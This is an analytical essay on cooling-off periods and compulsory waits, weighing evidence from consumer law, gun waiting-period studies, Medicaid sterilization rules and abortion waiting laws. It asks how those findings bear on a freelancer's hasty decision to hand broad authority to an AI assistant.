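People tend not to use their right to cancel, but some online shoppers use it often. *Cooling-Off Hot Deals* treats the right to withdraw as a nudge towards buying, and also raises the concern that some consumers return goods so habitually that the packaging and transport harm the environment. These shoppers have usually seen the goods, know how returns work, and don't have to face a salesperson.

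A company can also use the cancellation period to deflect blame. Sovern describes how a mortgage lender, First Alliance, defended itself in the press by pointing out that the borrower had passed up two chances to cancel. An assistant's provider could say the same to Dana about her lost client. *Cooling off periods in franchise contracts* (2017) argues that cooling-off laws have lasted because their justification kept changing, not because they solved the problems they were meant to solve.

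Hoeppner proposes reversing the default, so that the contract lapses unless the buyer confirms it. The ACCC now recommends this for unsolicited sales in Australia, with the confirmation separate from the sales conversation. Harrison, in *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work*, proposes turning the withdrawal window into a waiting period, with buyers confirming between 24 and 48 hours after signing and sellers unable to contact them in the meantime.

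Harrison's experiment gives little support to his confidence that customers who want a product badly enough will opt in, because nobody got in touch to opt in either. If inertia is that strong, presumed withdrawal would protect people from mistaken handovers largely by cancelling everybody's, including those of settled users. Only asking people directly changed any choices. In a sale, the person asking is usually the salesperson, who has a stake in the answer. An assistant could ask neutrally and accept either answer, but its provider would write the question and also has a stake in the answer.

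### What an undo period for an assistant would need

Telling Dana on the consent screen that she has fourteen days to cancel would copy the weakest version of these laws. She would see it at 11:40 at night, when she least wants to think about it and before the assistant has done anything she could object to. It would be better for the assistant to message her on Wednesday or Thursday and ask whether she wants to keep the arrangement, rather than remind her of her right to cancel. Because she has told the assistant to stop asking about her affairs, it should tell her when it accepts the delegation that it will still ask this one question.

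Dana also needs to see what the assistant has done. Someone who buys an encyclopedia can look at it before deciding whether to return it, but Dana delegated her correspondence so that she wouldn't have to read it. She might not know by the end of the fortnight that the assistant had agreed to a lower rate. A complete log of several hundred actions wouldn't help much. She needs a short list that starts with the money the assistant has spent, the promises it has made and the people it has written to.

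In Victoria, any cooling-off period that a trader offers on some distance sales must run for at least ten days after the goods arrive. According to Consumer Affairs Victoria, if a doorstep seller fails to tell the buyer about the right to cancel, the cooling-off period increases from ten days to six months. An assistant's undo period could similarly start when Dana receives the first report of its work, and stay open if she never receives one.

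The hardest requirement is restoring the earlier state. When a borrower cancels under the Truth in Lending Act, the lender loses its claim on the house and refunds the money, and the borrower gives back whatever she received. This works because the same law binds both sides. Dana's client has not agreed to reverse a deal if she cancels, so a renewal that the assistant has signed would stand. Consumer rights don't help her either, because she signed as a business.

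Consumer law often gives no right to withdraw when a transaction can't be undone. The European withdrawal button, according to the legal news site Mondaq, does not cover perishable or made-to-order goods. Sovern reports that merchants typically avoid having to recover goods by holding them back until the cancellation period ends. An assistant could likewise sort Dana's inbox and prepare her tax return immediately, but leave the renewal unsigned until she answers its question. If the client's Friday deadline comes first, the assistant would have to ask Dana sooner.

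Even the reversible changes take some work to undo. Switching off the assistant's access does not restore the mail filters it changed or the standing payments it cancelled, so the assistant would need to keep a record of the old settings. By the second week, it may also be halfway through six conversations with clients. If Dana cancels then, she needs to know who is waiting for a reply and what she has to do next, or taking back control could cause her to miss another deadline.

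## Do compulsory waits beforehand change what happens?

If Dana backs out during a compulsory wait, there is nothing to undo, because the assistant hasn't acted yet. The wait also protects people who don't know about their right to cancel or can't face using it. But everyone has to wait, including people who would never have cancelled, so the wait is justified only if it does some good.

The best evidence comes from gun sales in the United States, where some states make buyers wait between paying for a gun and taking it home. According to *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults*, six states and the District of Columbia had a wait for every gun in January 2024, and four more states had one for certain types, such as handguns. The waits ranged from 3 to 14 days.

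The reasoning behind handgun waiting periods would also apply to Dana's Tuesday night. *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) cites Loewenstein on passing feelings and a study that found 10% more domestic violence after the local football team unexpectedly lost. The paper adds that a delay may outlast the period in which someone could have used the gun, or deter a buyer whose bad motive is temporary.

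### Comparing states that changed their laws

Simply comparing states with and without waits would be misleading. States with strict gun laws also tend to have fewer guns, as *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* points out, so they would probably have fewer gun deaths anyway.

Most researchers therefore use a method called difference-in-differences. They measure how much the death rate changed in states that introduced a wait, and subtract the change over the same years in states that did not. If the rates in both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the difference is the effect of the wait.

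Suppose gun deaths fell from 10 to 8 per 100,000 in the first group and from 12 to 11 in the second. The wait's estimated effect would be the difference between the two declines, or one fewer death per 100,000. That estimate may be too high if deaths were already falling faster in the first group before the law changed. Legislators also tend to pass several gun laws at once, so the estimate may include the effects of the other laws.

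### Fewer gun homicides, probably

Luca and colleagues collected every change in state waiting-period laws from 1970 to 2014. The waits were typically between two and seven days. Their main model, slightly simplified, is

log(death rate) = state + year + β × wait + γ × background checks + controls

The state term accounts for permanent differences between states, and the year term accounts for changes common to all states in a given year. The controls include income, poverty and alcohol consumption. For gun homicides, β was about −0.19, a fall of roughly 17%, or 36 deaths a year in an average state. Homicides by other means did not change significantly, so people don't seem to have switched weapons.

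A state that chooses to introduce a wait may be changing in other ways too. Luca and colleagues therefore looked separately at the Brady Act, a federal law that required a five-day wait for many handgun sales from February 1994 to November 1998 so that police could check the buyer's background. By their count, the law created new waits in 19 states that had not chosen them. Gun homicides again fell by about 17%.

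Those 19 states gained background checks as well as waits, but another eight gained the checks without a new wait, so the two effects can be partly separated. The result depends on accounting for the checks, because in the simplest version of the Brady analysis, which leaves them out, the fall is about 10% and not statistically significant. The result also depends on correctly identifying which states gained a wait. Luca and colleagues classified 16 states differently from an earlier study of the Act by Ludwig and Cook, and they credit this more accurate coding for the robustness of their homicide result.

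They also let each state have its own long-term trend, to avoid crediting the wait with a decline already under way. The fall in gun homicides shrank to about 12% but remained significant. But a study reported by Medical Xpress (2018) found no consistent evidence that waits reduce homicides, and *Trends and Disparities* calls the evidence on homicides limited.

### Gun suicides

Suicides are more relevant to Dana, since her wait would be meant to protect her from her own decision. Luca and colleagues found 7% to 11% fewer gun suicides over the full period and 6% fewer in the Brady years. But when they gave each state its own trend and included all the controls, the reduction shrank to about 1%, which they could not distinguish from zero. Non-gun suicides rose by about 5%, though that was only borderline significant. These figures show no overall reduction in suicides from waits.

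This is a serious weakness but not a decisive one, because a state-specific trend can also absorb part of a real effect, particularly one that builds over several years.

Arnold and Priestley (2025) found a more favourable result using county death records from 1991 to 2019. ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* (2026), a summary from a social science data archive, reports that waits reduced gun suicides by about 5% and all suicides by 2%. Guns account for roughly half of American suicides, so a 5% drop in gun suicides alone would reduce total suicides by about 2.5%. This is close to the reported 2%, which suggests that few people switched to another method.

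The effect was largest in counties at least 50 miles from a state without a wait, presumably because people who live closer can get a gun across the border. This pattern makes the result more believable. If suicides had fallen for an unrelated reason, such as better mental health care, it's not obvious why the drop would be smaller near a border. The pattern also means a wait does less when people can drive a short distance to get the same thing without waiting.

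Another way to study waits is to look at what happens when a state drops one. Wisconsin repealed its 48-hour wait for handguns in June 2015. Its handgun suicide rate had already been rising compared with eight states that kept their waits, so a plain difference-in-differences estimate would have counted that earlier trend as an effect of the repeal. Powell (2026), in *Imperfect Synthetic Controls*, instead built weighted mixtures of states with matching histories and estimated that handgun suicides rose by about 30% over the four years after the repeal.

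That is a very large effect for a two-day delay, and it is barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). Powell also attributes more than half of the estimate to Indiana and Mississippi, neither of which is among the eight comparison states he lists. This may only be a labelling error, but it is a reason to be cautious about the exact figure.

A 2026 study in *JAMA Network Open* linked mandatory waits before buying a gun to a 13% lower firearm suicide rate, and licence requirements for carrying a concealed gun to a 9% lower rate, according to the Maryland Foundation for Psychiatry's *Gun Control Laws Linked To Lower Firearm Suicide Rates* (2026). A carrying licence doesn't delay a purchase, yet its link is nearly as strong, which suggests that other differences between the states may explain part of both figures.

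The wider literature on guns and suicide is also fairly weak. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, an overview of earlier reviews, found six that covered firearms and rated five critically low in quality. One of the more recent reviews concluded that firearm measures reduce suicides, but it noted small effects and significant problems with the methods.

### The largest estimate, and why to doubt it

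Hadah, Compta and Saffouri (2026), in *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S*, report a bigger effect than most earlier work, which they summarise as a fall of 2% to 7%. Using county death records from 1959 to 2019, they compared ten states that introduced a wait with thirteen that never had one. They used the counties and years without a wait to estimate what each county's suicide rate would otherwise have been, then subtracted that estimate from the actual rate.

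The study found 0.92 fewer firearm suicides per 100,000 people, a fall of 12%, while other suicides barely changed overall. It also reports very large falls among white people and among adults aged 55 and over, which are hard to reconcile with the overall figure.

The 12% is 0.92 divided by about 7.6, the average firearm suicide rate in the counties that introduced a wait. The table's figures for the other groups are calculated the same way.

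| Group | Reported fall per 100,000 | Average rate in counties that introduced a wait | Fall divided by that rate | Fall according to the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.92 | 7.6 | 12% | 12% |
| Men | 1.5 | 13.5 | 11% | 11% |
| White people | 14.4 | 12.6 | 115% | 37% |
| Aged 55 and over | 25 | 18.6 | 134% | 40% |

A suicide rate can't fall by more than 100%. The averages include years after the laws took effect, so the starting rates may have been higher. But a fall of 25 per 100,000 would be a 40% drop only if the rate among older adults had started at about 62 per 100,000, more than three times the average.

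The total doesn't add up either. If three-quarters of the people in these counties were white, a fall of 14.4 in the white rate would lower the rate for the whole population by nearly 11, but that rate was only 7.6.

Small counties are a likely cause of the problem. In a county with few older people, one suicide can make their suicide rate very high for that year. The study's averages give every county the same weight, so a handful of thinly populated counties could swing the result. Hadah and colleagues include the figure for older adults in the abstract, even though they acknowledge that it is not statistically significant (p = 0.18) and advise caution about these subgroups.

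Hadah and colleagues' finding that longer waits work better has similar problems. In the whole population, each extra day went with 0.74% fewer firearm suicides, significant only at the 10% level. At that rate, a five-day wait would reduce them by less than 4%, not the headline 12%. For older adults the estimate is 22.5% per day, which would imply an impossible reduction of more than 100% from a five-day wait. Hadah and colleagues call this evidence "suggestive" when they discuss the method, but "direct" in their conclusion. *Trends and Disparities* reports that waits of two to seven days have been the most effective, which doesn't fit a simple rule that longer is better.

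The results from states that repealed their waits are even harder to explain. Firearm suicides rose by 4.5% after repeal, as one would expect if waits save lives, but suicides by other means rose by 12.6%. Repealing a law about gun sales should affect firearm suicides most. Something else was probably raising suicides in these states, and firearm suicides might not have risen without it. Among people aged 55 and over, the group expected to benefit most from waits, firearm suicides fell by 5.1% after repeal.

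Hadah and colleagues acknowledge that other suicides rose more than firearm suicides, and they suggest two possible explanations. Waits may have been introduced alongside other changes, such as spending on mental health, or someone who plans to use another method may first try to buy a gun, and the wait may interrupt the crisis. The second explanation is possible, but it would have to apply to a great many people to account for the larger rise in other suicides.

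The results also seem to depend a good deal on the method. In the August 2025 version of an earlier draft, Hadah and Compta (first version 2021) used a different estimator on much the same data. They found an overall fall of only 0.47 per 100,000, which was not statistically significant, and firearm suicides fell slightly after repeal instead of rising. The 2026 paper reports that several estimators give broadly similar results for introducing a wait, though according to a footnote, the draft's estimator differs most.

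The estimate that waits prevent about 3,000 deaths a year needs a correction because it roughly matches 0.92 per 100,000 applied to the entire American population, including people in states without a wait.

The effect on firearm suicides could still be real. Studies with different data and methods mostly estimate a fall, and one of around 5% would be consistent with most of them. Their results differ on who benefits. According to Hadah and colleagues, Donohue, Cai and Ravi found that the effect was concentrated among younger people, the opposite of what Hadah and colleagues found.

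### RAND's verdict

The research organisation RAND spent ten years reviewing studies of American gun laws. It disregards studies that only find a correlation and looks for ones that track what happened after some states introduced a law and others did not (The Trace, 2020). An earlier edition of the review found "moderate" evidence that waiting periods reduce firearm suicides and total homicides, according to Arnold Ventures, which funds the review. Moderate is RAND's second-highest rating and requires at least two supporting studies and none that contradict them.

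RAND (2026) published the last scheduled edition of its gun policy report in January 2026, drawing on 207 studies, compared with 67 in the first edition. RAND singled out the requirement for a permit to buy a gun, not the waiting period, as having stronger evidence than before. But it still seems to find that waiting periods reduce homicides and suicides, since the Second Amendment Foundation's *Billionaire-funded 5th edition of RAND’s gun policy report*, a hostile account from a gun-rights group, lists this among the main findings.

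That is a respectable finding for a policy that bans nobody from owning a gun, but it covers only some of the outcomes people may care about. RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020), which introduced an earlier edition, warned that there was far less robust evidence about others, such as using guns for sport or self-defence.

### Two waits online

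Two British rules are a closer comparison for AI assistants than waiting periods for gun purchases. First-time crypto investors must wait 24 hours before investing. Online gamblers who have set a deposit limit must wait to raise it but can lower it immediately.

These two rules are more useful as designs than as evidence, because their existence doesn't show that they work. Regulators can be wrong about what a day's delay will do, and neither rule has anything like the decades of death records behind the gun studies.

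The crypto rule applies only to beginners, who are least likely to know what they are getting into. An assistant could likewise make Dana wait the first time she hands over a whole area of her affairs, but not when she adds a second email account to a year-old arrangement.

Under the gambling rule, raising the limit takes time because it exposes the gambler to more loss, while lowering it is always immediate. The equivalent for Dana would be a wait before the assistant's authority expands but not before it shrinks. Delaying increases also fits the model of present bias, since a gambler on a losing streak can't satisfy the urge to bet more with a higher limit that only arrives later.

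### How much of this applies to Dana?

The gun result seems to depend on a crisis that passes quickly, an irreversible act, and a lack of easy substitutes. Dana's case only partly fits these conditions.

A wait helps only if she asked mainly out of panic, because the panic will probably pass within a day or two but her workload won't.

Some of what her assistant could do is irreversible, but none of it is as serious as a suicide attempt with a gun. *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death* reports that about 90% of such attempts are fatal. It can be worth delaying a great many people to prevent very few deaths. Even if the overall estimate from Hadah and colleagues were right, a wait would prevent about one firearm suicide a year for every 109,000 residents. A delay that saved only one freelancer in 109,000 from a bad contract would not be worthwhile. Mistaken handovers may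 well be much more common than that, but no one has measured their frequency, and it can't be inferred from the gun studies.

The laws also delay only the dangerous part. A person waiting for a gun can still phone a friend or see a doctor, just as Dana could still get help with her inbox and tax return that night.

Dana could get around the wait by switching to another assistant within minutes, which is a lot easier than driving 50 miles. She could also have her current assistant sign the renewal as a one-off task, which is much safer because it covers a single contract that she knows about. A wait can therefore help even when people find substitutes. If people who can't get a gun right away turn to something less deadly, some of them will live. Similarly, people will keep more control if a wait leads them to delegate one task at a time instead of everything at once.

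A wait before buying a gun does little for somebody who already has one. Hadah and colleagues accept that it should mainly affect first-time buyers, though they think that delaying an additional gun may matter too. Dana may likewise have connected her email and bank accounts months ago so that the assistant could do small jobs. Her message on Tuesday would then remove the limits on how the assistant uses its existing access, without giving it any new access. A wait that applied only when she connected a new account would not delay that change. The gambling rule avoids this problem because it delays the higher limit rather than the opening of the account.

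Besides waiting, a gun buyer has to make a second trip to collect the gun, and some buyers may never return. The studies measure only the combined effect of the delay and the second trip. Their results are therefore better evidence for a wait that ends with Dana confirming her request than for one after which the authority starts automatically.

The biggest difference is that a wait to buy a gun can work without changing the buyer's mind about owning one. The danger is greatest while the crisis lasts, so a wait can save a life even if he collects the gun a week later and keeps it for thirty years. Dana's risk lies mostly in what the assistant does over the following months. If she waits a week and then makes the same grant, she has avoided little beyond whatever the assistant would have signed that week. The gun studies therefore give more support to delaying a single rash act, such as sending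 an angry email to a client at midnight, than to delaying a standing arrangement.

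## What does a compulsory wait cost people who have made up their minds?

Someone who waits a week for a gun can normally still buy it afterward, but a compulsory wait for an operation can outlast the most convenient time to have it, or the insurance that would have paid for it. A woman who never had any doubts may then go without the operation. The main example here is an American rule on sterilization that applies to patients on public insurance.

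### Why the Medicaid rule exists

Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, pays for over 40% of the country's births. If a woman on Medicaid wants a tubal ligation, an operation that permanently prevents pregnancy, she must sign a federal consent form and then usually wait 30 days. If she hasn't had the operation within 180 days of signing, her consent expires and she must sign a new form and wait again. The federal rule does not cover women with private insurance, though some states make them wait too.

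The rule dates from the 1970s, after doctors had sterilized many poor women without proper consent. According to an article carried by InsuranceNewsNet, the 1974 case Relf v. Weinberger revealed that federally funded clinics were sterilizing 100,000 to 150,000 girls and women a year, most of them poor and Black. A report from California's victim compensation board, CalVCB (2024), covers women whom doctors at a Los Angeles county hospital forcibly sterilized between 1960 and 1979.

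A month's wait between signature and surgery prevents a doctor from getting a signature from a woman in labour and operating the same day. The form also leaves a record. Most of the Los Angeles victims had no medical records to prove what had happened to them, and the hospital knew of none that survived.

Some groups still defend the rule for these reasons. The National Health Law Program's *Comments on Sterilization Consent Form*, sent to the government with 40 other organizations, calls it "a much-needed protection" against coercion. But an essay summarized in The Hastings Center's *After Roe* calls the wait clinically and ethically unjustifiable. The two sides are partly worried about different women. The defenders are concerned about women whom a doctor might pressure, and the critics about women who have decided for themselves and want the doctor to proceed. Nobody pressured Dana, so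 the main argument for the Medicaid rule doesn't apply to her, but the evidence about its burdens may.

### How often women go without

About half of American tubal surgeries take place during the hospital stay for a birth, when the patient doesn't have to arrange another appointment or find childcare. To meet the 30-day rule, she has to sign the form while she is still pregnant. That requires access to prenatal care, according to *Neighbourhood socioeconomic position, prenatal care and fulfilment of postpartum permanent contraception*. Someone also has to raise the subject at those appointments, which doesn't always happen, according to *Documentation of prenatal contraceptive counseling and fulfillment of permanent contraception*. A woman who first asks when she arrives in labour is too late to meet the rule, even if she is sure of her decision.

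*Medicaid and Fulfillment of Postpartum Permanent Contraception Requests* (2023) reviewed the records of 43,915 patients at four sites and identified 3,013 who planned to be sterilized and had either Medicaid or private insurance. Of those on Medicaid, 52.8% had the operation before they left hospital, compared with 70.8% of those with private insurance.

The two groups also differed in other ways, such as age, number of children and type of delivery. After the researchers adjusted for these, the odds of getting the operation were still 1.48 times as high with private insurance (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.87). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so multiplying the Medicaid patients' odds by 1.48 would raise their success rate from 52.8% to about 62%. Roughly half of the 18-point gap therefore remains after the adjustment. A year after the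 birth, privately insured women were still more likely to have had the operation, so delays of a few weeks can't fully explain the gap.

The wait only partly explains why Medicaid patients went without the operation. Of the 980 who didn't have it, 42.2% had a valid consent form when they gave birth, so something else must have stopped them. Nearly three in ten privately insured women also left hospital without the operation. If Medicaid patients had received it at the same rate as privately insured women, about 370 more of them would have had it, but about 600 would still have gone without.

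Sterilization may be delayed because operating rooms are full, doctors have medical reasons to wait, or patients ask to postpone it. At one North Carolina hospital, 93% of the women who had a caesarean also got the sterilization they had asked for, compared with 32% of those who delivered vaginally and needed a separate procedure. According to the InsuranceNewsNet article, shorter hospital stays after birth, introduced in the 1990s, seem to have affected sterilization rates more than the civil rights intervention of the 1970s. Overall rates don't show how many coerced operations the intervention prevented, but they suggest that practicalities matter a great deal.

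The other 57.8% had no valid form, but the wait wasn't necessarily to blame for these cases either. Some people may have signed too late or filled in the form wrongly, while others may have changed their minds and never signed. Still, *Contraception Use in Patients With Unfulfilled Permanent Postpartum Contraception Requests* cites several studies in which a missing form was the most common reason for an unfulfilled request.

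The national totals are rougher. Borrero, Zite and colleagues (2014), in *Medicaid Policy on Sterilization*, criticize the federal rule as a barrier for poorer women. They estimate that about 62,000 requests a year go unfulfilled, leading to 19,000 unintended births and 10,000 abortions at a public cost of $215 million, according to Medical Xpress (2014). These figures imply that nearly half of the women become pregnant, which is plausible because other research has found pregnancy rates of up to half within a year.

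*Contraception Use* gives a much higher total of over 350,000 unfulfilled requests, which is hard to believe. About 7% of the patients at the four sites planned to be sterilized. If the same were true for all of the roughly 3.6 million American births a year, there would be only about 250,000 requests, including the ones that hospitals fulfilled. Neither total counts only the women who didn't have the operation because of the wait alone.

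### Do people still want it later?

The pandemic caused a much longer delay for some women. *Outcomes for Women Denied Postpartum Tubal Ligation During the Initial COVID-19 Surge* followed 45 women who could not have the operation after giving birth. Eighteen months later, the researchers had information on 35 of them. Twelve had since had the operation, 17 were still waiting for it, and six no longer wanted it.

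Five in six had kept to their decision for about 18 times as long as Medicaid's wait. The study is small, and the six who dropped out may have found another contraceptive they liked without thinking their first decision was wrong. For the 17 still waiting after a year and a half, the delay was almost a refusal.

*Postpartum Patient Perspectives on the US Medicaid Waiting Period for Permanent Contraception* (2025) drew on interviews with 81 patients at four medical centres and analysed the answers of the 56 who had faced a compulsory wait. Some valued the wait because it helped them avoid regret, decide independently, and resist coercion or bias. Others said it interfered with their autonomy, harmed their relationship with their doctor, or gave them doubts they didn't want. Some were indifferent, and many were misinformed about the rule.

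The women who liked the wait had often changed their minds, while those who disliked it still wanted the operation and often hadn't got it. We would expect this if the wait helps people who would otherwise make a mistake while burdening those who are already sure. Hindsight may also play a part, since a woman who didn't have the operation may prefer to believe the wait saved her from something.

A compulsory wait may create unwanted doubt, so not every changed mind should count as a success. If Dana's assistant tells her to wait a week, she may take this as a hint that something is wrong with her plan and abandon a handover that would have suited her.

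### Does the wait reduce regret?

*Robot-Assisted Tubal Reanastomosis after Sterilization* reports a study in which 20.3% of women sterilized at 30 or younger regretted it within 14 years, compared with 5.9% of women who were older when sterilized. The sample was not representative, but a one-in-five chance of regretting something so hard to reverse would justify a fair amount of inconvenience if the inconvenience prevented that regret.

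No study appears to show that the 30-day wait reduces regret. *Facteurs déterminants le regret après ligature tubaire* (Boufettal, Mahdaoui and Samouh, 2014) lists time for reflection among the factors linked to regret after tubal ligation. But it covered only 52 women in Morocco, 25 of whom had regrets, and did not test a longer wait. Three-quarters of the women had not known about the possible complications, and more time alone would not have informed them. A proper test would follow similar women for years and compare those who had to wait with those who did not.

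I expect any effect to be modest, because much of the regret comes from events a woman can't foresee. For example, women who later wanted children with a new partner were more likely to regret the operation, and a woman of 28 can't know whom she will meet at 35, even after a month of careful thought. Dana might similarly regret her handover in two years because her business has changed, and waiting a week now wouldn't prevent that.

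Better information may help more than extra time. *A Decision Aid to Support Tubal Sterilization Decision-Making Among Pregnant Women* reports a randomized trial of a web-based guide for women on Medicaid. Compared with usual care, the guide raised knowledge scores by 20.8 percentage points, a large effect. It also lowered scores for decisional conflict (how unsure or torn the women felt) by 5.8 points, a small to medium effect. Women whose doctors had already counselled them benefited too.

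These improvements are in understanding and may not reduce regret. But a guide doesn't take a month and can't make anyone miss an operation. The federal process, by contrast, often seems to leave women without fully understanding the surgery, according to Ms. Magazine's *Reformed Consent*. *Final Federal Sterilization Consent Recommendations* (2023) proposes checking who gets sterilized and why, and how good their counselling was. These checks would address coercion more directly than a wait does.

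### Time to think, or a second trip?

Differences between American abortion laws make it possible to separate the effect of time to think from the practical trouble of waiting. Before the Supreme Court allowed states to ban abortion in 2022, about half the states made patients wait, usually 24 hours, after receiving compulsory information. Some let patients receive it by phone or online, so they needed only one trip to the clinic. Others required patients to receive it in person and then come back.

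*Cooling off or Burdened?* (Myers, 2021) studied abortion waiting periods by comparing states, as most of the gun studies did, using data from 1992 to 2018. Waits that required only one trip to the clinic had little effect. Waits that required two trips reduced the abortion rate by 8.9%, increased second-trimester abortions by 19.1%, and increased births by 1.5%. If time to think had changed many minds, one-trip waits should have reduced abortions too.

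Two-trip laws also make women hear the information face to face, which might persuade some of them, so the comparison isn't perfect. But the increase in births was largest in counties far from a clinic and in those with high poverty or unemployment, where a second trip would be harder to make. There is no obvious reason why women in these counties would be more open to persuasion.

Since 2001, Arkansas had required a 24-hour wait before an abortion, but patients needed only one trip to the clinic. In April 2015, the state extended the wait to 48 hours and required a separate visit to receive information. In *Another Day, Another Visit*, Altındağ and Joyce (2022) compared abortion rates just before and after the change and found an immediate fall of 17%. The fall was largest among unmarried adults with children, who would have had to find childcare twice. Both changes took effect together,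 so their effects are hard to separate, but Myers's results for one-trip waits suggest that the second visit mattered more than the extra day.

The table sets these results beside earlier ones from Mississippi and from Tennessee, which Lindo and Pineda-Torres studied in 2019. Myers reports both.

| Law | Abortion rate | Abortions in the second trimester |
|---|---|---|
| One-trip waits across states | Little change | Little change |
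| Two-trip waits across states | Down 8.9% | Number up 19.1% |
| Mississippi, 24 hours and two trips | Down 10% to 19% | Share up 17% to 26% |
| Tennessee, 48 hours and two trips | Possibly down, but too imprecise to tell | Share up 62% |
| Arkansas, from 24 hours and one trip to 48 hours and two | Down 17% | Not analysed |

The evidence is less consistent on which groups are most affected. Myers found that the effect on births was about 2.5 times as large for Black women as for white women, but in Arkansas the abortion rate fell more among white women (22%) than among Black women (14%). In *The impact of mandatory waiting periods on abortion-related outcomes* (2022), de Londras, Cleeve and colleagues reviewed 34 American studies for the World Health Organization. They found that women were delayed by longer than the legal wait, and that the burden was heavier for those who were poor or had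 to travel. Six of the studies suggested that more pregnancies continued, while seven found no such effect. The reviewers recorded the direction of each result but not its size, and did not screen out weaker studies.

### How 72 hours became eight days

In 2012, Utah became the first state to require a 72-hour wait and two visits before an abortion. Roberts, Turok and Belusa (2016), in *Utah's 72-Hour Waiting Period for Abortion*, recruited 500 women at their information visit and interviewed 309 of them three weeks later. By then, 86% had had an abortion and 8% no longer wanted one. Most of the rest had miscarried, discovered they had never been pregnant, or were still trying to get an abortion.

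The women who had an abortion had waited eight days on average. When the researchers asked why it had taken longer than 72 hours, 48% mentioned the availability of appointments and 19% their own arrangements. Only 6% said they had wanted more time to think. The extra visit cost an average of $44, and 6% of the women had to tell someone about the abortion to get there. A woman interviewed for *Spatial dimensions of telemedicine and abortion access* went to a clinic in Nevada because she found that the 72 hours would turn into a couple of weeks. In another Utah study, described in George Washington University's *New in Women's Health Issues* (2016), nearly two-thirds of women reported negative effects from the rule.

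For each woman who no longer wanted an abortion, there were about eleven other women, even if the wait caused every change of mind. It probably didn't, because 2% to 7% of women don't go ahead even in places with little or no compulsory wait, though that figure includes miscarriages.

Roberts and colleagues also found that, by the follow-up, 27 women no longer wanted an abortion, were still deciding, or had passed the clinic's time limit. At the first visit, before the wait began, 11 of them had said they would prefer to have the baby, nine had preferred an abortion but felt conflicted, and only seven had preferred an abortion and felt no conflict. The clinic would therefore have identified 20 of the 27 by asking a few questions at that visit.

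In *Do 72-Hour Waiting Periods and Two-Visit Requirements for Abortion Affect Women's Certainty?*, Roberts, Belusa and Turok (2017) asked the same women how the wait had affected their certainty. It had made no difference for 74%, while 17% felt more certain and 8% less. Among women who had been highly conflicted at the start, 33% became less certain, compared with 4% of those with little conflict. *Abortion Waiting Periods and Decision Certainty Among People Searching Online* (Jovel, Cartwright and colleagues, 2021) likewise found that people in states with a waiting period were no more certain than people elsewhere.

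More than a third of the Utah participants did not complete the follow-up, and they may have differed from those who did. A bigger problem in applying the results to Dana is that she decided in a panic at 11:40 at night, while most of the Utah women had decided before they arrived at the clinic. If the assistant asked how sure she was, she would say "completely", so a question that works for identifying doubtful patients might miss her. A wait could therefore help her more than it helped the Utah women.

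### Deadlines, and people with no time to spare

A woman who misses the chance to be sterilized after giving birth usually has to wait at least six weeks for another. The later operation also requires additional anaesthesia and may be riskier, according to The Well News' *Obstetricians Call for Shortening ‘Discriminatory’ Postpartum Sterilization Waiting Period*. Pregnancy-related Medicaid used to end 60 days after the birth, so she had about 18 days to have the operation. Crystal, a 35-year-old patient in *A qualitative analysis of Medicaid beneficiaries perceptions*, expected that her next insurance wouldn't pay for it. Most states have since extended the coverage to a year, but a woman still has to find time for the operation while caring for a newborn.

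Canada's original assisted-dying law made patients wait ten days after their request, and some could lose the mental capacity to give final consent before the wait ended. Partly for this reason, Parliament removed the wait in 2021 for people whose natural death was reasonably foreseeable, while requiring at least 90 days of assessment for everyone else. France requires 15 days between a detailed quote and cosmetic surgery, but that wait carries less risk because most patients could have the same operation a month later. There seems to be little good evidence on whether either country's wait prevented regret, so these rules are more useful for comparing what people can lose by waiting.

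How much the wait harms Dana depends mainly on Friday's contract renewal, so the assistant should ask about deadlines before the wait begins and offer to handle urgent items as separate tasks.

The same week's wait would do much less harm to a freelancer who has an accountant, or a partner who can answer emails. Dana turned to the assistant because she was swamped and had nobody else to ask, which makes her more likely both to decide badly and to be harmed by a delay. A provider could make things worse by exempting its business customers and keeping the wait for individuals, much as the federal rule covers women on Medicaid but not those with private insurance.

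The gun studies gave some support for asking Dana to confirm when the wait ends, but the abortion studies show that a second step can also stop people who haven't changed their minds. Tapping "yes" is far easier than travelling to a clinic twice, so it should stop fewer of them. But in Harrison's consumer experiment, nobody got in touch to opt in, and Dana could easily miss a message that lands among the unread emails she was trying to get rid of. If her request then expired, as a Medicaid form does, she would have to start the wait again. The assistant should at least ask again, somewhere she is likely to see the message, before it treats her silence as a no.

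A provider should also not assume that everyone who never confirms was saved from a mistake, since many may have been too busy to reply. It could contact some of them later and ask whether they still want the handover. In the pandemic study, most of the women who had still not been sterilized wanted to be.

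## When is friction a safeguard and when is it sludge?

The same week's wait might save one freelancer from a bad contract and cause another to lose her best client. Most writing on when friction is worth imposing is about government forms and unwanted subscriptions, but much of it also applies to Dana.

### What counts as sludge

The economist Richard Thaler popularised the term "sludge" in a 2018 editorial, *Nudge, not sludge*. Ten years earlier, he and the law professor Cass Sunstein had argued that institutions should arrange choices so that people choose better "as judged by themselves", without losing any options. Sludge is the reverse, or "nudging for evil". In Quartz's *Sludge takes nudge theory to new manipulative levels*, Thaler says sludge has two features, "friction and bad intentions". His example on the podcast Freakonomics was the "unsubscribe trap", where a customer joins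 with one click but has to phone, wait and listen to a sales pitch to leave.

Sunstein (2019), in *Sludge and Ordeals*, uses "sludge" for any friction people meet when they want to go in some direction, whatever the intentions behind it. If sludge required bad intentions, a wait sincerely designed to help Dana could never be sludge, however much harm it did. Sunstein accepts that some sludge is good but thinks there is far too much. Americans spent 9.78 billion hours on federal paperwork in 2015, worth about $196 billion at $20 an hour.

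Sunstein lists five possible justifications for friction: checking that people qualify for something, protecting them from their own impulses, guarding privacy and security, directing scarce goods to those who most want them, and collecting useful data. His examples of protection against impulses include "are you sure?" prompts, waiting periods for guns, and delays before marriage or divorce. He warns that these justifications are usually "far more attractive in principle than in practice".

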